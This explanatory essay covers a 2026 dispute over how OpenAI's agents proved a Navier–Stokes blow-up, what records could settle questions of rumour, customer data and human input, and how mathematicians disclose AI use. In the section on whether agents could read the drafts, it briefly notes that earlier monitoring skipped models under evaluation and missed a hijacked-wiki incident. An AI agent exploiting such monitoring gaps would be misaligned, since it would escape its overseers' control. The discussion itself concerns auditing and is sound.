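Suppose the receipts program uses a trick to separate the tax from the total, and a rival developer recognises it from her own unreleased app, which she had discussed with the same model in May. The engineer's transcript would show whether a person typed the trick in or the model read it on a web page that weekend, but not what the model had learned before Friday evening.

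Two mathematicians faced this question on a much larger scale in September 2026, when OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

### A rumour and 88 hours

The Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations is whether a fluid's motion, if it starts smooth, always stays smooth, or whether the fluid's speed can grow without limit in a finite time, called a *blow-up*. The Euler equations are a simpler version for fluids without viscosity, the internal friction that makes honey slow to pour. Either set of equations can include a *force*, an outside push such as gravity or a propeller. A blow-up with a force counts as a solution to the official problem, provided the force is smooth.

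Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, worked on blow-ups with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge for about a year. They used several AI models, and Buckmaster says they put all their drafts into OpenAI's Codex. The table lists their dates next to those in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

| Date | Buckmaster and Alpöge | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Find a blow-up for the Euler equations with a smooth force | |
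| 22 August | Verify the proof in Lean | |
| 28 August | | Begins training a new internal model |
| 1 September | | Hears that two Millennium Prize problems have been solved, and sets agents to work on all the open ones |
| 3 September | Buckmaster emails a mathematician at OpenAI about the rumour | The mathematician replies the same day and asks for details |
| 5 September | | Agents finish a Navier–Stokes proof, about 88 hours after the first launch |
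| 6 September | Buckmaster has two calls with OpenAI | Finishes the Lean formalization, which took 17 hours, and tells the pair about the proof |
| 7 September | Release three results just before midnight, with a statement by Buckmaster | |
| 8 September | | Releases its proof and its account of the work |

The two groups proved different theorems. Buckmaster and Alpöge proved blow-up for the Euler equations with a force, and OpenAI recognises that they did so first. OpenAI's agents proved blow-up for the Euler equations without a force, then for Navier–Stokes with a force. Buckmaster and Alpöge believed they had also proved it for an easier version of Navier–Stokes, but they had not finished checking the proof.

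### What the rumour gave away

Both sides agree that OpenAI started after hearing about the pair's work in some form. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had heard Anthropic's models had solved a Millennium Prize problem and was curious whether its own models could too. It remains unclear how much mathematics OpenAI heard along with the rumour.

eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026), a collection of posts from those days, includes an attempt to trace it. Elliot Glazer, who runs mathematics at Epoch AI, found that none of the OpenAI employees spreading the rumour could trace it to anyone outside the company. The number of solved problems changed from one to two along the way. In what Glazer heard was the original version, Claude had proved both Navier–Stokes and the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem, to be true. For Navier–Stokes that would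 presumably mean that blow-ups never happen, the opposite of what OpenAI's agents proved, so it would have been a poor guide to the solution.

Other people described a more informative leak. Buckmaster says Alpöge had received tips that someone had passed information about their progress to OpenAI. Kevin Bryan, an economist in Toronto who was defending OpenAI against the charge of training on the pair's data, wrote that its AI had taken an approach based partly on rumours of a promising strategy. He gave no source. OpenAI says its researchers and agents did not see any of the pair's work before its release. That statement rules out reading a draft, but it may not rule out hearing someone describe the approach.

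A rumour can be useful even if it contains no mathematics. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, compares the case with computer security, where knowing that a program has an unfixed flaw can be enough to prompt someone to set agents looking for it. So even if OpenAI found its proof independently, the timing could still be due to Buckmaster and Alpöge.

The first prompts, with their dates, would show what OpenAI's researchers knew when they began. If they had heard about the pair's strategy, they might have favoured a smooth force over other approaches in the early prompts. OpenAI says they did not, and that it gave different groups of agents all four official versions of the problem, two of which require a proof that solutions stay smooth and two a blow-up.

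Later prompts matter too, because OpenAI changed course during the run. It says it moved agents from the other Millennium Prize problems to Navier–Stokes after seeing their Euler result, which had taken about 50 hours. The run ended on Saturday, 5 September after 88 hours, so it must have begun on Tuesday morning or later. The Euler result therefore can't have arrived much before Thursday, 3 September, the day Buckmaster wrote to OpenAI. His email did not name the problem, but a reader who knew he studied fluids could have guessed it.

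This may well be a coincidence. The Euler result was a good enough reason to concentrate on Navier–Stokes, and nothing public shows that the person who received the email told the team about it. A dated log of the prompts could show whether the change of course came before the email.

### "Very little human input"

Sébastien Bubeck, the OpenAI researcher who led the talks with the pair, first texted Alpöge. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, he wrote that an internal model had proved Navier–Stokes "with very little human input" and offered to share everything, including the human prompts.

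Buckmaster says that OpenAI's staff then showed him a prompt during the calls and told him that the model had received only the problem statement. But colleagues kept sending Bubeck corrections, and Buckmaster gradually learned that a team had been involved. The team had begun with the unforced problem and had tried the model on easier ones first. Someone had also prompted Codex to produce the prompt he was shown.

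OpenAI's published account supports much of what Buckmaster says he learned. About 100 agents solved the Euler problem, one of a set of easier questions. People then gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes and encouraged different groups to try different approaches. They used Codex to combine the groups' most useful insights into new prompts, and the group that found the proof received such prompts. OpenAI switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model when it became available.

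Bubeck's description could still be accurate if "input" means mathematical ideas. He says nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, so they could not have contributed meaningfully to the mathematics. But people did intervene by choosing the easier problems, moving the agents and deciding to pool their results, so giving the same model only the problem statement would not repeat what OpenAI did.

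The scale of the run also makes "very little" hard to interpret. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once. The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion output tokens, and the whole effort about 300 billion. Willison calculates that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which puts the Navier–Stokes share at about $6.5 million. The internal model's actual cost may be quite different, although OpenAI's own estimate was also in the millions.

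With the full prompt history and the agents' messages, outsiders could trace where the important ideas came from. OpenAI says the combined prompts drew on the agents' intermediate results. If so, the key steps in each of those prompts should appear earlier in some agent's messages. A step that appears first in a prompt probably came from a person or from a source outside the run.

The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages on Navier–Stokes, too many for anyone to read, but a program could search them for the first appearance of a particular construction. A specialist would then have to check the passages it found, because two agents can describe the same idea in different words.

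OpenAI says it offered to let Buckmaster and Alpöge see all the prompts. Its public release on 8 September contained only a write-up and a Lean formalization, without the history needed for this search. Two months later, *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that the company's lack of transparency was still causing problems.

#### The disagreement over authorship

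Buckmaster also says that Bubeck twice asked for Alpöge to be removed as an author because he worked for Anthropic. Bubeck replies that he never asked for Alpöge to be removed from his own work. He says they were discussing a rewrite of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof with Buckmaster as lead author, and that he thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. Both statements can be true if Buckmaster meant the Navier–Stokes paper and Bubeck was denying a claim about the Euler paper.

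Buckmaster recalls that when he said he would go public, Bubeck asked, "Why would you ruin your career?" Bubeck has apologised for his choice of words and says he withdrew the remark immediately. Alpöge was not on the calls, though he later wrote that he overheard some of the conversation from a hallway. Outsiders can read the text message but must rely on the participants' recollections of the calls. An agreed written summary, sent to everyone that evening, would have recorded the offers and which paper each one concerned.

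### Could the agents have read the drafts?

In his statement, as eChai Ventures quotes it, Buckmaster wrote that he had not seen OpenAI's proof and did not know how the model had worked or whether it had used the pair's data. He added, "I am not accusing anyone of anything." He was more pointed the next day, when he asked publicly whether it was ethical to use a customer's data to try to scoop them.

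The pair's drafts could have reached the agents directly, if a person or an agent opened them during the run, or indirectly, through the model's training. OpenAI denies direct access. According to TNW, Noam Brown, a researcher at the company, said in a post that no one there had read what the pair typed. Brown also said the agents worked on high-security computers with no live connection to the web. They could read only a stored copy of the internet.

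OpenAI could support this denial with two kinds of log. The first lists the pages that the agents opened and the date of the stored copy. The second records access to customer data and would show whether anyone had opened the pair's Codex sessions. An outside auditor could examine both without publishing a customer's data or any of OpenAI's methods.

Neither log is conclusive if it covers only the permitted routes. Brown acknowledged that OpenAI used to monitor only deployed models, not models under evaluation, and TNW notes that no monitor caught an earlier incident involving a hijacked German wiki. OpenAI says it monitored and isolated the Navier–Stokes agents. An auditor would want evidence of this from the network itself, recorded where the agents could not change it.

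### Why training data is the hardest record

OpenAI was less definite about training. It considered an indirect contribution unlikely, but said it "cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" helped improve its models. Alpöge credited the company for admitting this.

The pair's account settings might answer the question quickly. Axios reports that OpenAI doesn't train on enterprise customers' conversations by default, while people with personal ChatGPT accounts have to opt out. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) says that personal users of Codex also have to opt out. Buckmaster says he paid for the tools from his own research funds, but that doesn't show which kind of account he and Alpöge had or which settings they chose. If OpenAI's rules excluded all their sessions from training, OpenAI would only have to show that it followed those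 rules.

If the sessions were eligible, the next thing to check is the date of the newest user data in the training set. The date training began doesn't establish this, because a company can begin training in August on data it collected in March. Buckmaster was therefore wrong to conclude that OpenAI had admitted using data from after the breakthrough because it began training the model on 28 August, 13 days later. OpenAI would also need to give a date for the further-trained version that the agents used later.

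An early cut-off date would only partly help OpenAI's case. Buckmaster says the pair put drafts into Codex throughout the project, so data from the spring could include their earlier steps but not the August proof.

After removing the names from a set of conversations, a company may have no easy way to find those of a particular customer. The mathematics would still be there, so an auditor with the pair's permission could search the training data for unusual formulas from their drafts. A match would show that OpenAI had included the material. Finding no match would be weaker evidence that it had not, because "data derived from their usage" might also mean summaries, ratings or rewritten examples. Willison complains that AI companies do not explain what it means to use someone's data to improve a model.

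Even a match would not show that the drafts had helped. The model does not keep a list of sources for each idea, and asking it would not help, since its answer could be plausible but false. The most direct test would be to retrain the model without the pair's conversations and see whether the agents still found the proof. Researchers would have to repeat the test several times because runs vary. The agents' work alone cost millions of dollars, so probably no one would pay for this.

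A cheaper experiment would be to run the prompts and harness from September on a model whose training data ended before the pair began their project. If that model found the same proof, the drafts were not necessary. If it failed, that might be because older models are worse at mathematics.

The documents that companies already publish are too general to show where an AI system's ideas came from. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), prepared under the EU's AI Act, describes the types and quantities of data used for that model. A reader can't tell from such a summary whether the data included one customer's drafts. The Navier–Stokes agents also ran on a different, unreleased model, which this summary doesn't cover.

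### What a shared method can prove

Buckmaster became suspicious when he heard that OpenAI's proof used a force. He and Alpöge had quietly chosen that approach, he knew of almost nobody else using it, and he did not think a model would find it within days from the problem statement alone.

People who had seen the proofs disagreed about how similar they were. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that the Navier–Stokes proof follows a similar method to the pair's, while Bubeck said the Euler proof used totally different means. Altman thought the approaches looked different. Alpöge's first impression was that OpenAI's proof resembled another Euler proof, which he and Buckmaster had not released. If he is right, the resemblance deserves a closer look, because the agents could not have read that proof in a published paper.

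However, the general method was public. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that both groups relied heavily on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain. Their technique combines an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution of the equations, into a new solution that blows up. By 2023 they had used it on a version of the Euler equations, but the force became too rough to satisfy the official rules when the layers were combined. Both groups found ways to keep it smooth.

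OpenAI's agents could have found this work in their stored copy of the internet, and the company's 166-page proof cites it. The prompts also gave some agents a reason to look for it, because the official versions that require a blow-up allow a smooth force.

A shared method is stronger evidence of copying when an independent group would be less likely to choose it. Suppose someone starts with a 10% suspicion of copying and thinks that a group that copied would use this method 90% of the time. Their suspicion should rise to 25% if an independent group would use the method 30% of the time, and to about 91% if an independent group would use it only 1% of the time.

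Buckmaster's argument depends on a figure close to 1%. That may be a fair estimate for a small team of mathematicians, most of whom were using computer simulations to look for blow-ups. It is probably too low for thousands of agents told to try many approaches, because there were enough of them to explore unpopular ones.

Arbitrary details are better evidence than a good method of where an idea came from, because a group working independently has no reason to choose the same ones. Alpöge mentioned that he and Buckmaster had made puns such as "smooth criminale" from the name of a construction in their unreleased proof. If that pun appeared in the agents' messages, it would be very unlikely to be a coincidence. The same is true of an unusual mistake that both groups made, or an unnecessary constant with the same value.

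Some evidence also suggests that OpenAI's model could have done the work independently. The Euler result that led its agents to Navier–Stokes had no forcing term, so it differed from the theorem Buckmaster and Alpöge had proved. OpenAI said that by 21 September the same model had solved more than 100 other long-standing problems across most areas of mathematics. It seems very unlikely that all of those solutions relied on customers' nearly finished proofs.

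Other researchers were also getting close. Within three hours of Buckmaster's release, Anima Anandkumar of Caltech announced that her group had used a neural network designed for physics to find a singularity for the Euler equations without a force. Tao noted that her group still had no rigorous proof of the singularity's stability. He had also said that nothing in principle seemed to prevent extending the pair's method to Navier–Stokes.

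Independent work prompted by a rumour seems more likely than copying, given the public evidence. That judgement is based mostly on what the model did elsewhere, and the records of this run could still overturn it.

Published sources are easier to trace, since anyone can compare two papers without a transcript. In August, three mathematicians objected to how OpenAI presented its ten Astra results, as Howlett reported in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. One of them, Stephen Miller, said the sphere-packing result relied on his 2016 paper. OpenAI promised updates in line with academic practice.

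### A one-line denial

One of the August results was the first construction of a non-sofic group. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) recounts that the group theorist Andreas Thom and a colleague in Dresden had spent months using ChatGPT to work on related mathematics. A month before the Navier–Stokes dispute, Thom asked two OpenAI researchers whether those conversations had entered the training data, and whether the system could access them while it worked on the proof.

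Mark Sellke of OpenAI replied in one sentence that it had not happened. Thom now calls this answer dishonest because he thinks it addressed only direct access. Sellke may instead have answered hastily and sincerely believed what he said. He could have avoided the ambiguity by addressing access and training separately and saying how he knew. OpenAI did better in its September statement, where it denied access and admitted uncertainty about training.

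Thom was surprised that Astra had used his approach, because most researchers favoured a different one. But The CyberSec Guru's *Did OpenAI’s Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician’s Private ChatGPT Conversations?* reports that the decisive step built on methods he had already published with Gábor Kun. As with Navier–Stokes, the model could have learned them from the literature. Thom has not claimed to have proof that OpenAI used his conversations, but he has asked the company to disclose the basis for its denial.

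He does know that he turned off training on 29 June, which narrows the question to earlier conversations. Other researchers who discuss unpublished work with an AI should record when they turn off training and which product and plan they used. They should also save their sessions and keep dated copies of their drafts, ideally with a hash commitment for each. These records would not prevent a company from training on eligible data, but they would give an auditor specific material to search for.

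Companies should record why they started a project. Before launching the first agent, a team acting on a rumour can save the message, its date and the name of whoever passed it on. OpenAI disclosed that a rumour had prompted the Navier–Stokes effort. With the original messages, it could also have shown how much information they contained.

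## Writing the disclosure statement and meeting the rules

Most authors only have to explain how they used AI, usually in a paragraph at the end of the paper. Several groups have written rules for that paragraph, and their requirements differ considerably.

### What the rules require

AI companies face the longest list of demands. Before releasing its internal model's results in October 2026, OpenAI approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board. They instead formed an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), according to its website. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, writes that the nine members are unpaid and have signed nothing that limits their public statements, apart from ordinary confidentiality.

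In September the group asked mathematicians how companies should release such results and had over 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) describes the resulting recommendations as having the support of "a clear plurality of respondents", which could be less than half. The group first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. If they continue, they should do the following:

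- For each result, publish the model's name, the prompts, at least a summary of the reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost.
- Formalize the proof as far as possible, or state how much of it they have formalized.
- Explain how they came to use AI on that problem. If they release many results together, they should also explain how they chose the problems and how many of comparable difficulty the models failed to solve.
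- Search the literature for the ideas in the proof and cite the papers that introduced them, even if the model found the ideas independently.
- Deposit the results in a repository that no AI company controls and that records later changes.

OpenAI's October release met only some of these recommendations. The recommendations also apply only to papers that nobody yet understands. If a mathematician fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it, the group asks for the usual preprint, peer review and talks. This leaves a gap, because even if a mathematician understood every line of an AI's proof, readers would still not know how the AI had found it.

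The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* is for individuals. It grew out of a conference of about 60 people in September 2025, and Tao notes that the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. Mathematicians who follow it include a section called "Tool and computational resource disclosure" in their papers, though the declaration does not prescribe its form. If they cannot trace where an idea came from, they should state that too.

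The most complete list is the reporting checklist by Jiang and colleagues, meant for large AI mathematics projects. It has seven fields: the target, the verification, the workflow and resources, the outcomes, the artefacts, the human contribution, and originality and review. Authors fill in each field or mark it "not applicable", so readers can tell whether something was left out or didn't apply. They should also publish a "replay bundle" of exact prompts, raw logs, tool outputs and failed branches when it is lawful and practical.

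*Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, McNeice and colleagues, 2026) sets out a draft standard for every field of research. The second of three consultations, which covered this version, ran from July to October. The project is part of the World Conference on Research Integrity. The draft sorts AI use into 18 tasks, from generating ideas to editing, and leaves several of the harder questions unresolved.

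Journals generally require less. The London Mathematical Society requires authors to name the AI tool and describe how they used it, and its editors may ask for more. The medical editors' committee (ICMJE) has a similar rule in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*. *Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the policy of the Philippine surgical journal PJOHNS, is unusually strict about prompts.

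| Rule | Whom it binds | Tool | Prompts | Traces | Time and cost | Failures | Human role | Formalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGMAI | AI companies, as advice | Name | Yes | At least a summary | Both | Yes, for large releases | How the company chose the problem | As far as possible |
| Leiden Declaration | Mathematicians, voluntarily | Name | No | No | Computing resources | No | Responsibility | Where feasible |
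| Jiang and colleagues | Nobody yet | Name and settings | Yes | If practical | Computing and search budget | Yes | Interventions, corrections and choices | Axioms, versions and match with the written claim |
| Weaver and colleagues | Nobody yet | Not specified | Perhaps whether authors kept them | Perhaps whether authors kept them | No | No | Perhaps how people checked the output | No |
| London Mathematical Society | Its authors | Name | No | No | No | No | How authors used the tool | No |
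| ICMJE | Authors in medical journals that adopt it | Name | No | No | No | No | Purpose of the use | No |
| PJOHNS | Its authors | Name and version | In full | No | Date and time of the query | No | How authors used the tool | No |

The most detailed rules are voluntary. The binding ones don't require authors to report how many times the AI failed, so an author could follow every journal rule in the table and still give readers no way to estimate how often the AI succeeds.

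### How many authors comply

For *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) opened all 152 papers that appeared on the preprint server arXiv in classical analysis and representation theory from 14 to 18 September 2026. He found no AI statement in 85 of them (56%). In another 53 (35%), the authors reported using AI for the mathematics. In 8 they reported using it only for such things as language or figures, and in 6 they stated that they had used none.

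De Bie thinks the 35% is probably too low. If the statements were accurate, the true share could be from 35%, if none of the authors who didn't say used AI for the mathematics, to 91%, if all of them did. The sample also covers only two subjects in one week, just after the Navier–Stokes announcements, when authors may have been thinking about AI more than usual.

He also wrote individually to the roughly 300 authors, asking them to add a statement or suggesting how to improve the one they had. He got 33 replies, and several authors promised to add a statement when they revised their papers.

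Disclosure rates in other fields vary widely. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found disclosure statements in 64% of the 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, an AI conference, and in 40% of the 3,216 accepted at EMNLP 2025, a language processing conference. In medicine, *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) reports that between 3.3% and 5.7% of authors submitting to BMJ and JAMA Network journals disclosed AI use, and adds that these figures are probably too low. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) cites a much larger study by He and Bu, in which about 70% of the journals had an AI policy but only about 0.1% of the papers examined from 2023 onwards disclosed any AI use. The rate had reached 0.43% by early 2025.

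The hundredfold gap in disclosure rates does not show an equal gap in honesty between computer scientists and other researchers. The count by He and Bu covers earlier years and published papers, while the medical figures come from submissions. ICLR also encouraged authors to include a separate section on AI, which probably increased disclosure.

A high disclosure rate doesn't guarantee useful statements either. Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same three-paragraph statement, word for word, in 95 ICLR submissions that didn't share authors. The statement includes everything most readers want, even a promise of full responsibility, but 95 groups are unlikely to have used AI in exactly the same way.

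### Uses too small to report

The London Mathematical Society requires authors to declare any use of AI, even to improve the language. Under the draft global standard, authors would disclose only uses that substantively shape or replace human judgement, or otherwise substantively influence the research or its reporting. The test is whether another researcher in the field would reasonably need to know about the use. Grammar correction normally falls below that threshold, although many small uses can add up to a large one.

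Other rules have a similar exemption. The checklist of NeurIPS, another AI conference, doesn't require a declaration if authors used AI only for writing, editing or formatting, according to the copy reprinted in *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026). The *Science* family of journals exempts copy editing but not translation, according to the commercial guide Manusights.

*Springer Nature journal policies* (2026) sorts uses of AI by risk. Polishing language is green, which means it is permitted and disclosure is encouraged. Suggesting a method is amber, so authors have to disclose it and check the output. Generating the core reasoning without disclosure is red and forbidden. An AI-written proof could therefore be acceptable or break the rules, depending largely on whether the author discloses it.

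Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists to rate from 1 to 5 how necessary disclosure is for 21 tasks. Generating synthetic data scored 4.02, proposing hypotheses 3.54, writing or editing code 2.96, and finding relevant literature 2.46. Springer Nature puts cleaning data in the green category, but it scored 3.24, higher than writing or editing code. Ratings rose by about half a point when the AI did most of the work and people supervised it loosely. Editing the paper was among the tasks that respondents thought least in need of disclosure, yet 96.5% of the ICLR statements mention it.

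There is a decent argument for leaving small uses of AI out of the disclosure statement. An author who discloses using AI for translation may reveal that English is not their first language, and some referees may hold that against them. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest hiding such disclosures until the review is over. But authors who rely on the exemption should be careful with the word "proofreading" because, as De Bie points out, it can mean checking either the English or the mathematics.

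### Stating that no AI was used

Weaver and colleagues list four things a missing disclosure statement can mean today. The authors may have used no AI, used it only in minor ways, used it substantially and decided not to disclose it, or never considered whether it mattered. De Bie's 85 papers could include all four cases.

One remedy is to require a statement from everyone, as many journals do for conflicts of interest. Elsevier's submission form already requires an answer even from authors who used no AI, according to the University of Göttingen's *AI Transparency Requirements for Journal Submissions*. De Bie also recommends an explicit statement, though he found that some authors needed convincing. Weaver and colleagues record objections that the requirement adds work for everybody, treats AI as uniquely suspicious, and may look silly once nearly everyone uses AI.

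The requirement seems worthwhile for now. It takes one sentence, and an author who hides AI use then has to write something false instead of leaving something out. But "no AI" is becoming difficult to state truthfully. *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology* (2026) notes in its AI statement that ordinary literature search tools now include AI. A narrower statement such as "We used no AI for the proofs or the text" is safer and tells readers more.

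### Prompts and the names of models

In November 2023 the *Science* journals began to require the full prompt in the methods section, as Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* reported. Few of the rules in the table go that far. A single prompt fits in a methods section, but a project with three hundred prompts needs a repository that the paper can link to. If the prompts contain confidential material, authors can at least state whether they kept the prompts and who may see them.

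Leaving out the model's name is harder to defend. Some of the authors De Bie contacted refused to name their model, and one referred him to a long footnote in another paper. De Bie doesn't report their reasons. The Linux developers who removed product names from their tag objected to giving companies free advertising, and a mathematician might well feel the same. The refusals have some support among readers, since fewer than half of Mohapatra and Pruthi's respondents wanted statements to name the model. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest this may be because the few widely used models have roughly equal abilities.

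Leaving out the model's name is reasonable if the AI only corrected the English. But AI systems differ widely in research mathematics. The five systems in First Proof's third batch solved between zero and nine of the same ten problems. Without the model's name, nobody can repeat the work or learn what that model can do. An author who dislikes advertising could write "a commercial language model" in the paper and put the name and version in the repository. This would give readers what they need, though it might not satisfy a journal that requires the name in the paper.

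### Whether companies owe more

In *A Modest Proposal*, Peter Woit of Columbia University wants everyone who uses AI agents to follow the ethical standards of experimental science and explain in detail how the agents produced the result. The Leiden Declaration calls on collaborations between mathematicians and companies to meet at least the standards mathematicians expect of their colleagues. The Advisory Group asks companies for much more, including money to help people understand what the models have proved.

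There are good reasons to ask companies to disclose more than individual mathematicians. Outsiders often can't rerun an unreleased model, so the company's account is the only evidence. The company's harness can record time, cost and failures automatically, whereas a mathematician with a monthly subscription may not know what one proof cost. The company also profits if readers overestimate the model.

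But an individual who announces that "AI solved my problem" is also making a capability claim, and readers need to know the number of attempts just as much. So the amount of detail should depend mostly on the claim. De Bie would have every author disclose funding from an AI company or early access to its models, since either gives the author some of the company's stake in the result.

Companies and individuals also differ over responsibility. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from a meeting of 32 mathematicians in October, holds that neither formal nor AI checking replaces the authors' responsibility for a paper's claims. Authors cannot take that responsibility in the usual sense for a proof that nobody understands. The Advisory Group would instead have the company pay to have the proof understood.

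### The case for compulsory disclosure

Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, argues that journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences should urgently require detailed disclosure. Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, helped select papers for SODA 2027, a leading algorithms conference, which received about 50% more submissions than expected. At least 12 of the 42 papers he handled were poor and relied heavily on AI.

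Half of the 12 submissions were obvious, but the others were harder to detect. One received good scores from experts who read the polished opening pages and did not notice that the later proofs had no substance. The people who submitted another paper admitted that they had never read it. An AI had written the whole paper, and they wanted to see whether it would get past the referees, whose comments they planned to use to train their model.

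SODA already required authors to disclose AI use. Kretschmer complains that the rule was too vague to be useful. Authors who broke it wasted reviewers' time and were rarely disciplined, and few of the well-intentioned ones gave enough detail to help.

The 12 in 42 comes from one reviewer's pile, so it may not hold for the conference as a whole. In *I'm Skeptical of AI Disclosures*, Turner (2026) objects that honest authors have to explain themselves while dishonest ones can leave the box empty, and that no detector can reconstruct how somebody worked. He admits that this is awkward, because he requires disclosures from his own students. He reports that the *Journal of the American College of Cardiology* doesn't require them, though authors who use AI to conduct the research still have to describe that use in the methods.

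A detailed disclosure rule would make it easier to deal with people who submit papers they haven't read, even though they would probably lie on the form. If authors have to state who checked each proof, and the proofs after page ten are empty, the referee can show that the statement is false without proving that an AI wrote anything. Editors can reject the paper for the false statement alone. The American Journal of Political Science's *AJPS AI Policy* already makes failure to disclose AI use grounds for rejection.

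Voluntary AI disclosure has not worked very well. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) argues that a voluntary system never produces a workable standard, and compares AI disclosure with preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they collect data. Many researchers first took preregistration as an accusation, but over about a decade it became a mark of good work, largely because leading journals required and displayed it.

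Reviewers would also need instructions. Li (2026) observes in *AI Disclosure Without Protection* that publishers require authors to disclose AI use but rarely tell reviewers how to interpret it. A compulsory rule without such guidance could easily produce more statements like the one in the 95 ICLR papers. Asking for facts that differ from paper to paper, such as theorem numbers and how many attempts were made, would make copying harder.

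### A full statement and a vague one

Most papers need only a sentence or two of disclosure. *The Disclosure Tax* (2026) recommends a plain acknowledgement for routine help and a more careful, specific sentence only when the AI contributed to the ideas.

Some recent papers are good models for longer statements. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) has separate entries for experiments, writing, theory and citations, and all but the writing entry explain what the authors checked. *The unintended consequences of large language models* identifies which author used which model. Two asked for proof strategies, one had a model check proofs, and one used no language model. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) follows the Leiden Declaration and states that the authors derived the mathematics themselves and used AI to check the algebra. None of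 the three statements gives the number of attempts or the cost.

Suppose two mathematicians, Ruiz and Haas, have proved two theorems about networks. Their statement could read:

> Haas chose the problem and proved Theorem 1 without AI. For Theorem 2, we gave GPT-6 Astra (ChatGPT, 5–23 October 2026) the statement and our proof of the even case. Thirteen of its fourteen attempts failed. The other contained the weighting argument in Lemma 5, which neither of us had considered. Ruiz repaired a gap in the proof's last step. Nine attempts to extend Theorem 2 to directed networks failed. Claude Opus 5.5 found two sign errors in Section 4, which we corrected. It also translated Lemma 5 into Lean, and Haas checked the formal statement. We have not formalized the rest. We wrote all the text, and Ruiz checked every proof and reference by hand. The project took us about 60 hours and $40 in subscriptions.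 Our repository contains every prompt and output, including the failures. No AI company funded us or gave us early access. We take full responsibility for the paper.

They could only write this if they had counted the attempts as they went along. Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, recommends a short record, kept during the work, of the choices that AI shaped. Without one, Ruiz and Haas might have written:

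> The authors used AI tools to assist with parts of this research and reviewed all output.

This is true, but it would be equally true if the AI had only corrected punctuation or had proved both theorems. A reader would probably credit Ruiz and Haas with the weighting argument, which was Astra's. Another mathematician with a similar problem would not learn that Astra succeeded in one of fourteen attempts with the even case already done, and in none of nine attempts at the harder version.

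Without the full statement, the referee loses the most practical information: that a computer has checked Lemma 5, and that the last step of Theorem 2 is an unformalized human repair to an AI's argument. A referee with little time should check that step first.

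## What a missing record does to trust

A referee can at least learn from Ruiz and Haas's vague statement that they used AI. Many announcements give readers less information. A company posts the finished work, writes that its AI made it alone, and publishes nothing about how. Readers who can't check the claim still have to decide whether to believe it, and the company's silence is part of their evidence. How much that silence should count depends mainly on how often companies publish nothing even when their claims are true.

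### How much to infer from silence

Suppose a reader thinks the receipts company's "alone" claim is as likely to be true as false. Suppose also that companies publish their records 80% of the time when such a claim is true and 20% when it is false. (A company with a false claim might still publish because it doesn't think a hint counts as help.) Out of 100 true claims and 100 false ones, 20 true and 80 false claims would come without a record, so a claim without a record would have a 20% chance of being true.

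Now suppose that companies often have other reasons for secrecy, such as customers' data, and publish the record for only 30% of true claims and 10% of false ones. Of 100 true and 100 false claims, 70 true and 90 false ones come without a record, so the chance that such a claim is true is 70 in 160, or about 44%, only slightly below the reader's initial 50%.

In both cases, publishing a record is good evidence that a claim is true, even before anyone reads the record. A claim with a record has an 80% chance of being true with the first set of figures and a 75% chance with the second. So where most companies publish nothing, readers should trust a company much more if it publishes a record, but only slightly less if it doesn't.

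Both sets of figures could apply to the same company. If it sells its harness, it would keep the harness private whether or not "alone" was true, so a reader can learn very little from its absence. But a company whose AI succeeded on the first try would probably want people to know, so if the number of runs is missing, the 20% figure is probably more accurate.

A reader who starts out 90% confident because the company's earlier claims held up should still be about 69% confident after the silence in the first example. But the earlier claims have to be of the same kind as the new one. OpenAI's many correct proofs are a good reason to expect its next proof to be correct, but they reveal little about how much its staff helped.

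### When silence means the worst

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published a stronger version of this argument in 1981. Suppose five companies sell AI systems that succeed on 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% of tries. Each company can prove its rate at no cost, and customers know this. If nobody publishes, customers expect 50% from every system, so the two best companies gain by publishing. Customers then expect 30% from the other three, which gives the company at 50% a reason to publish. Once it does, the company at 30% has a reason to publish too. Only the worst company stays silent, and customers correctly conclude that its rate is 10%.

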